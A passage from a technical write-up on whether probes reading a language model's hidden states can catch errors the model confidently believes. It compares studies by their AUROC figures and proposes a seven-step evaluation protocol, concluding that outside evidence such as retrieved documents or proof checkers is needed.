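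Goel and colleagues planted errors that the models hadn't made themselves, so their results can't settle whether a probe can catch errors its model believes. Planted errors are easier to spot than a model's own. Kumaran and colleagues measured this on trivia with d′, the distance between right and wrong answers in standard deviations of the model's internal evidence. It was 1.67 when Gemma judged its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUROCs of 0.88, 0.97 and almost 1.

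Gemma judged 68% of its own wrong answers to be correct. The probe on its hidden states predicted those judgments, so a detector using only that signal would catch roughly the third of errors that Gemma itself would flag.

### Errors the model repeats every time

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can help with confident errors. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a dataset of questions that require calculations from company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

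The probe averaged the hidden states over the whole response, two thirds of the way through the layers. Wang compared it with a classifier that combined three token-probability scores with P(True) and had the same training labels. These are the AUROCs among confident answers:

| Model | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
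| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The samples all agreed for every answer in this comparison, so the probe couldn't have succeeded by detecting disagreement among them. Its lead was largest on sign errors and on calculations where the model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would catch 40% of Qwen's confident errors, compared with 25% using the combined output signals.

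But the probe that read only the question and the filing already had most of this advantage. It had no access to the model's answer, so it must have detected questions that the model tends to get wrong. Reading the answer as well added 0.04 for two models and almost nothing for Llama. The baseline didn't include a classifier trained on the text of the questions, which might have learned some of the same patterns. In a pilot on all answers, a probe trained on a model with random weights scored 0.625 using only traces of the text.

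The probe was also specific to its dataset. Moving it between FinQA and another set of financial questions reduced its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output signals. Wang's probe can therefore help a company decide which answers to check on a familiar task, but these results are weak evidence that it detects false beliefs in general.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to expect that training such a probe will be hard. It used the logit lens to compare confident right answers with wrong ones that a model repeated in at least five samples. In models trained to follow instructions, predictions for both settled in the same late layers, with no early sign of an error. A trained probe could still find a difference that the logit lens misses, as Wang's did.

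### Changing the training examples

Giving more weight to conflict cases, where the model's verdict is wrong, can make a probe less dependent on belief. Of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, 560 were right and endorsed, 40 right and rejected, 100 wrong and endorsed, and 300 wrong and rejected. To make each group count equally, we would multiply their weights by 0.45, 6.25, 2.5 and 0.83 respectively. A probe that used only the model's verdict would then be right on half of the weighted examples, which is no better than chance.

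Equal weighting adds noise, because 40 answers now make up a quarter of the training signal. It also doesn't guarantee success. Lu's correctness direction weighted the four groups equally but still mostly followed the model's verdict. A logistic regression might do better, since it can give the belief direction a negative weight to cancel the overlap. Mixing contexts in training worked for Jayabahu and for Lampinen and colleagues, but their models weren't honestly mistaken. Cheang and colleagues' probes remained weak on associated hallucinations even when trained on them.

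### A test for confident errors

A researcher who wants to know whether a new probe catches believed errors could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect verdicts and samples.** Ask the model to judge every answer, and sample each question several times. Decide in advance what counts as confident, and check the answer key wherever the model firmly disagrees with it.
2. **Split the data by question.** If different answers to one question appear in both training and test data, the probe can memorise the question. When Subhnil and colleagues split by trace instead, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with the training data, and the smaller model's adjusted difference between one-step failures and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points. Questions about the same document should also stay together.
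3. **Hold out conflict cases.** Keep enough of them for the final test, even if others go into training. Lu obtained between 249 and 2,146 per model and subject. Wang's smaller dataset had only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and for two of the three models the probe's lead could have been zero.
4. **Build the strongest baseline without hidden states.** Train it on the same labels, with the question, the full response, token probabilities, P(True) and agreement among samples, then measure the conditional gain. The type of classifier matters too. In Subhnil and colleagues' study, a logistic regression on the text features scored 0.755 and 0.738. Against that baseline, the probe would have cleared the 0.05 margin for both models.
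5. **Compare answers within a question.** Use pairs of similar length that the model judged with similar confidence.
6. **Test on a new domain.** Fix the probe, its cutoff and the direction of its scores beforehand, so that a reversed ranking counts as a failure.
7. **Report confident errors separately.** Give the share that the probe catches and the share of confident right answers that it wrongly flags, along with the AUROC between the two groups.

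The last comparison is useful because it holds the model's verdict fixed. Together with the conflict cases, it distinguishes three things a probe might have learned. The table shows the AUROCs we would expect if the probe had learned only one of them:

| What the probe has learned | Endorsed right vs endorsed wrong, across questions | The same, within a question | Rejected right vs endorsed wrong, within a question |
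|---|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Which topics the model gets wrong | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether the answer is true | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

Real probes will usually mix these. Wang's confident answers resemble the first column of results, except that they use agreement instead of endorsement, and the probe did well on them. Results for the other two columns would show whether the probe could correct a belief or only detect a risky question.

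### What new labels cannot supply

No choice of labels can give a probe a fact that the model never learned. Because the model is usually wrong about obscure people, labels could train the probe to give a low score to the guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, but nothing would lead it to score her real birthplace any higher. Rollout rates don't help either. In a capability gap, almost no continuation reaches the right answer, so the rates show that the model is failing but not what the right answer is.

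Reliably catching errors that the model believes requires evidence from outside the model. That evidence could be a retrieved document for a birthplace, test results for a program, or a proof checker's check of every step for a mathematical argument.

These checks also miss errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9% of a model's failed solutions. The solution about the farmer's cows would pass a check for false equations because 260 × 30 is 7,800. The error is treating a week as 30 days, so a checker would have to compare the calculation with the question to catch it. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one the user meant to ask about.
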